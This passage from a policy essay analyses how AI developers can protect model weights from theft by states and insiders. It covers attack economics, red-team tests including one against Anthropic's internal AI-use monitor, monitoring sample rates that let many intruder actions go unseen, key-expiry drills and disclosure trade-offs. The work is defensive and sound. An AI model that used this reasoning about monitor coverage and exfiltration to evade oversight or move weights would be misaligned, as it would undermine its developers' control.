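Without a penalty, the testing costs more than twice what the model is worth to the thief, whatever the operation's size. Testing each layer of defence separately is much cheaper. Ten failed attempts on each of four layers would put the chance of beating any one layer below 26 per cent, and the chance of beating all four below half a per cent. This takes 40 smaller tests instead of 598 complete ones, but works only if the layers are independent.

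AI agents make some tests affordable. Britain's AI Security Institute paid $168 a run, and at that price 600 attempts would cost about $100,000. These tests would cover only what an AI agent can do over a network. No lawful test can include threatening an employee's family, and few developers would wait years for testers to place a spy on the staff.

Tests so far have been much smaller than a state's operation. In February and March 2026 a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI use. The tester found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. On RAND's scale, one capable person working for a few weeks counts as OC2, though this tester had inside help.

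### Audits, alarms and drills

An auditor can check whether the measures a company describes exist and whether staff follow them. Anthropic has proposed a law that would require developers to hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them and to report serious security incidents within 15 days. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, a rating and assignment system would stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, says the company has also begun working with embedded evaluators.

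The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that audits will have much effect unless somebody decides what counts as a failure and what the consequences are. He also observes that developers have not given embedded evaluators full employee access, partly to protect trade secrets. Auditors need to see the most sensitive systems to vouch for them, but each auditor given that access is another person a spy could recruit.

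Time to detection is easier to measure, provided the developer counts from when the intruder enters. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that contractors at data-labelling firms had obtained a key that let them use its models outside their assigned work. It contained the problem within 90 minutes. But the tip came from outside, and the access had been open for several weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nobody took any weights, but the 23-day transfer in the earlier example could have finished in that time, so responding quickly after such a late detection might not have prevented a theft. Testers can measure the time from entry to detection by breaking in on a date the security team doesn't know.

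Sampling affects this interval too. Anthropic's monitors checked only 0.2 per cent of some internal AI traffic. If the sampling is random, an intruder who takes 100 separate actions has an 18 per cent chance of having at least one examined. The chance reaches 50 per cent at about 350 actions, and the monitor may still fail to identify the intrusion when it examines one.

The owner of a foreign cluster can rehearse a seizure. The owner tells the custodians of the keys, without warning, that soldiers have entered the site, and observers time how long the last machine takes to lose the weights. If keys last an hour but the custodians take four hours to reach one another and agree, a captor may have five hours with the weights. Making the keys expire in half an hour would shorten that by only half an hour. The drill should include restoring the service, because custodians who have never restored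 it may hesitate in a real crisis.

### What an attack would cost now

An estimate of the attacker's cost should be based on the cheapest way to carry out the whole attack, because that is the way the attacker will choose. It should also include the cost of replacing the secret software flaws the attacker risks exposing, which Ladish puts at millions of dollars.

Such estimates go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes how suspected state groups, criminals and politically motivated individuals all used Claude in hacking operations within six months, and tries to measure how much it helped them. An estimate should therefore give its date and name the AI tools it assumes attackers have.

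The value of stolen weights to an attacker can also change. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic expects weight theft to become more attractive as the company closes other ways to extract its models' capabilities. In the earlier example, the break-even chance was 33 per cent when an open model gave a state 70 per cent of what it wanted. It would fall to 17 per cent if the substitute gave the state only 40 per cent. A developer that blocks distillation should therefore strengthen its weight security at the same time.

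### Where the leading companies stand

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. It relied on two unnamed people for the ratings, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", as Free Press Journal (2026) reports.

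In February 2024 Ladish guessed that most developers were somewhere between SL2 and SL3. If both judgements are right, the two companies have risen by less than one level in nearly three years. RAND (2024) estimated that developers could carry out all of its most urgent recommendations within a year.

Babel's *FT*, a Ukrainian summary of an earlier Financial Times article, describes how OpenAI tightened its security by July 2025. The company moved much of its technology to isolated systems, put fingerprint locks on some rooms and blocked internet connections unless someone had specifically approved them. The new ratings suggest that these steps were not enough to reach SL4.

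Anthropic's August risk report covers protection against criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not against sophisticated insiders or governments that use chains of previously unknown flaws. The company says that no frontier developer can yet stop those attackers. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it plans "moonshot R&D for security" against the best-resourced ones.

In November Anthropic postponed the training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues, set up restricted clusters for its most sensitive models, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus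 on safety work* reports that he also said Anthropic would extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Part of the time is for alignment, the work of making models behave as intended, so not all of the delay can be counted as security work.

Neither company disputed the rating in the replies ProtoThema published. Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed attackers needed more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models was a national security matter that required government and industry to cooperate. OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

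If the rating is roughly right, denial alone probably doesn't deter a capable state. Suppose SL3 defences leave an ordinary $10 million state operation with a 20 per cent chance of stealing a model worth $2 billion (an illustrative figure). The state's expected net gain is $390 million, so deterring it would take an expected penalty at least that large. With the 9 per cent chance of punishment in the earlier example, the penalty would have to cost the state $4.3 billion.

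### Is protection against the strongest states feasible?

Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, uses the half-joking term "security doomer" for people who think that nobody can protect AI systems from the most capable states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He considers the view reasonable. Attackers have many ways in and need to succeed only once, and even owners with strong reasons to protect their secrets have lost them. Chinese hackers took 22 million records from the American government's personnel office, including details from security-clearance forms, and stole designs for the F-35 fighter through less secure companies in its supply chain.

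But the owner can deter theft without making it impossible. A $1 billion operation breaks even at a 50 per cent chance of success if the model is worth $2 billion to the attacker, but at only 5 per cent if it is worth $20 billion. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much the weights are worth to a state.

Brundage's goal is to make stealing the weights cost far more than recreating them. A $1 billion operation with a 20 per cent chance of success costs $5 billion on average per stolen model, so a state that could train an equivalent for $3 billion would do better to train one. This argument is weaker for a state that can't get enough chips to train a rival model soon. Export controls make stolen weights harder for such a state to use, but they also remove its main alternative to theft.

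He thinks this goal is realistic for weights because the files are large and few people need direct access to them. He also points to cryptographic keys, which companies keep secret even though billions of people rely on them. But a frontier model is much harder to protect in use than a key.

Defences that only delay a theft can also help to deter it. If they delay it by a year, the fourfold annual fall in training costs could reduce the value of the weights from $2 billion to $500 million. An operation that costs $200 million, including the expected penalty, would then need a 40 per cent chance of success to break even, up from 10 per cent. However, the state may target a newer model instead, so the developer has to impose the delay again with each release.

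The time lost to security measures should be weighed against the lead a theft could erase. Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months. If a stolen model would erase that lead, a six-week delay is worthwhile when it cuts the chance of theft by at least 12 percentage points for a 12-month lead, or 23 points for a six-month lead. A smaller cut would be enough if the improvements also protected later models. A permanent slowdown is harder to justify. Brundage gives the example of a security measure that halves the pace of research, which he says no company would accept. At half speed, a nine-month lead would disappear in 18 months without any theft. He therefore wants the strictest protection for only some models, with developers able to trade convenience for security as the stakes rise.

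*Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 essay from Situational Awareness, argues against Brundage's focus on weights. It claims that algorithmic secrets need the strongest protection years before weights do, because they will matter more than a cluster ten or a hundred times larger. Brundage responds to this kind of concern by arguing that protecting most ideas would cost too much, and that they are valuable only to someone with the hardware to use them. But the need for hardware would do little to stop a state with plenty of chips.

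### Publicity and secrecy

Publicising a defence helps it deter attackers but can also help them get past it, so a developer has to choose what to reveal. The developer can ask whether each measure would still work against a thief who had read about it.

| Defence | What an informed attacker learns | What to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Keys held abroad; expiring licences | Seizing the site will not keep the model running | The design, and the results of drills |
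| Two-person approval | A spy needs at least two helpers | The rule, but not who can approve |
| Upload cap | How long a theft would take | That a low cap exists, but not how traffic is checked |
| Decoys | Some files and passwords are traps | That they exist, but not where |
| Monitoring | Which activity escapes attention | An audited detection time, but no thresholds or sampling rates |
| Known weaknesses | Where to start | Nothing publicly; everything to auditors |

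Anthropic has publicized some of its defenses while withholding details that could help attackers. In October 2024 it announced that it would sweep its offices for hidden listening devices, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. The announcement gives attackers little help as long as nobody outside the company knows when the sweeps take place. The August 2026 report lists ten controls that protect the weights but redacts caveats on six of them, without identifying which six. An attacker learns that weak points exist but has to probe to find them. Anthropic also withheld some flaws in its monitoring to keep them out of search engines and future models' training data.

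Any company can call its security excellent, so attackers have little reason to believe such claims. A result from a respected tester is more convincing, especially if the tester states the budget and would have published a failure. Publishing a bad result, however, can encourage an attack. Suppose a state needs a 10 per cent chance of success to attack and had put its chances at 5 per cent. If the Financial Times report leads it to raise that estimate to 15 per cent, it now has reason to attack, even though the defences haven't changed. The same report may also persuade legislators to pay for better defences. It is probably best to share ratings first with a government that can act on them, then publish them after a fixed time for repairs.

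### Who should pay

In the earlier example, a company acting in its own interest would spend $30 million on monitoring, although society would gain from spending $480 million. Ladish guesses that SL5 might take about a third of an AI company's budget. If only one company paid this, it would fall behind its competitors.

A mandate removes that disadvantage among companies under the same government. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that AI companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, proposes stricter rules for more dangerous models. Low-risk models would stay unregulated, while developers of the riskiest would need government-audited data centres, staff with security clearances and state secrecy for their methods. Many people at American developers are not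 US citizens, and Brundage warns that requiring clearances for everyone could destroy the advantage the rules were meant to protect.

RAND did not intend its security levels as a compliance regime. A developer can satisfy a list of measures and still have a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly secured server. Regulators could instead require developers to withstand a simulated attack with a stated budget, and raise the budget or update the tools as attacks get cheaper. Regulators would need skilled testers, whom developers also want to hire.

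Another option is liability. Amodei wants AI companies to remain responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with safety laws. This would give developers more reason to consider the public's losses from their carelessness. But people can't sue over an undiscovered theft, and victims of a foreign state's cyberattack might never learn that it involved a stolen model.

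Governments can help with things companies can't buy. Rosen wants the United States to give developers classified threat assessments and specialist advice. Brundage suggests public money for confidential computing and for free, well-documented software that lets staff use a model without reaching its weights. Otherwise, each developer would have to solve much the same problems alone. Arnold describes security spending as a joint investment by government and industry. That description is fair if taxpayers get audits and enforceable standards in return.

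Developers could also share a secure site. If four of them split the $480 million, each would pay $120 million, which is less than the $210 million in spending and expected losses that each would face alone, so they might join without a subsidy. The site would hold four models, but a second stolen model would probably be worth much less to a thief than the first, because leading American models are often only a few months apart. If each were worth as much as it would be alone, full deterrence would take four times the monitoring and the saving would vanish. The larger problem may be that staff from four rival companies would work in one place, where a single flaw could expose all four companies.

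### One developer, two clusters

Suppose a developer trains its models at a cluster in its home country and serves many of its users from a $10 billion cluster abroad. Its newest model is worth $2 billion to a hostile state, and a year-old model is worth $500 million. These figures are illustrative.

The most likely serious thief at the domestic cluster is an intelligence service working through a hacked supplier or a recruited employee. The developer keeps its newest weights there, on a network without internet access, and requires two of 20 vetted people to approve each transfer. It caps outgoing data at 4 kilobytes per second, so even a model compressed 16 times would take a year to copy out. The cap allows enough data for text and code but too little for a public service. The developer also buys spare transformers and cooling parts, and keeps an encrypted backup at another domestic site,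 with the key held elsewhere.

Testers estimate that a theft would cost a state $300 million and have a 10 per cent chance of success. The state also expects a penalty of $50 million on average. Its expected costs of $350 million exceed its expected gain of $200 million, so it should not attempt the theft. It would go ahead if the model were worth more than $3.5 billion to it, or if better hacking tools cut the operation's cost below $150 million. If a government thinks the model will decide a war, the developer can do little except tell its own government that the risk remains. Deterring theft of the weights also does not protect the valuable ideas that researchers know.

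At the foreign cluster, the developer worries more about the host government. It serves only year-old models there, holds the keys at home and makes them expire every hour. Attestation blocks altered software, the developer reruns sampled answers to look for hidden data, and no local employee can release a key. Users who need the newest model connect to a separate, closely guarded service at home and accept a short delay.

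These measures protect the model but not the chips. A host that sees an even chance of having to pay full compensation would still expect to gain $5 billion by seizing the site. Chips with two-week licences would cut the value of the seized hardware to $77 million. A 20 per cent chance of extracting the old model would add another $100 million, but the host would still expect to lose about $4.8 billion. Until such chips are on sale, the developer has to rely on its home government to threaten the host with losses of more than $5 billion, perhaps by withholding future chips. If the developer doubts that threat, it should rent computing there or build a smaller site. A missile could still destroy the cluster, so the developer reserves enough capacity elsewhere to keep serving its most important customers.

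The developer writes down in advance what would show that its defences were failing and what it would do.

| Sign of failure | Likely meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody uses a decoy password | An intruder is inside | Cut outside links and search from the earliest possible entry date |
| Outgoing data exceeds what the logs explain | Weights may be leaving | Stop the flow until staff can account for it |
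| Testers find a route to the newest weights for under $150 million | Theft now pays | Delay the next training run and close the route |
| Several approvers report approaches from strangers | A service is recruiting | Call in counterintelligence and replace the approvers |
| A revocation drill takes more than an hour | A captor could outlast the keys | Stop serving the model there until a drill succeeds |
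| The host demands local control of keys | It may be preparing to take over | Move the weights out before negotiating |

Someone outside the product teams needs the authority to carry out these responses, since most of them interrupt a service or postpone a launch. The figures in the table also matter because they help outsiders judge a company's promises. Anthropic has promised to extend its delay if it is dissatisfied in January, but it has not said what result would satisfy it.
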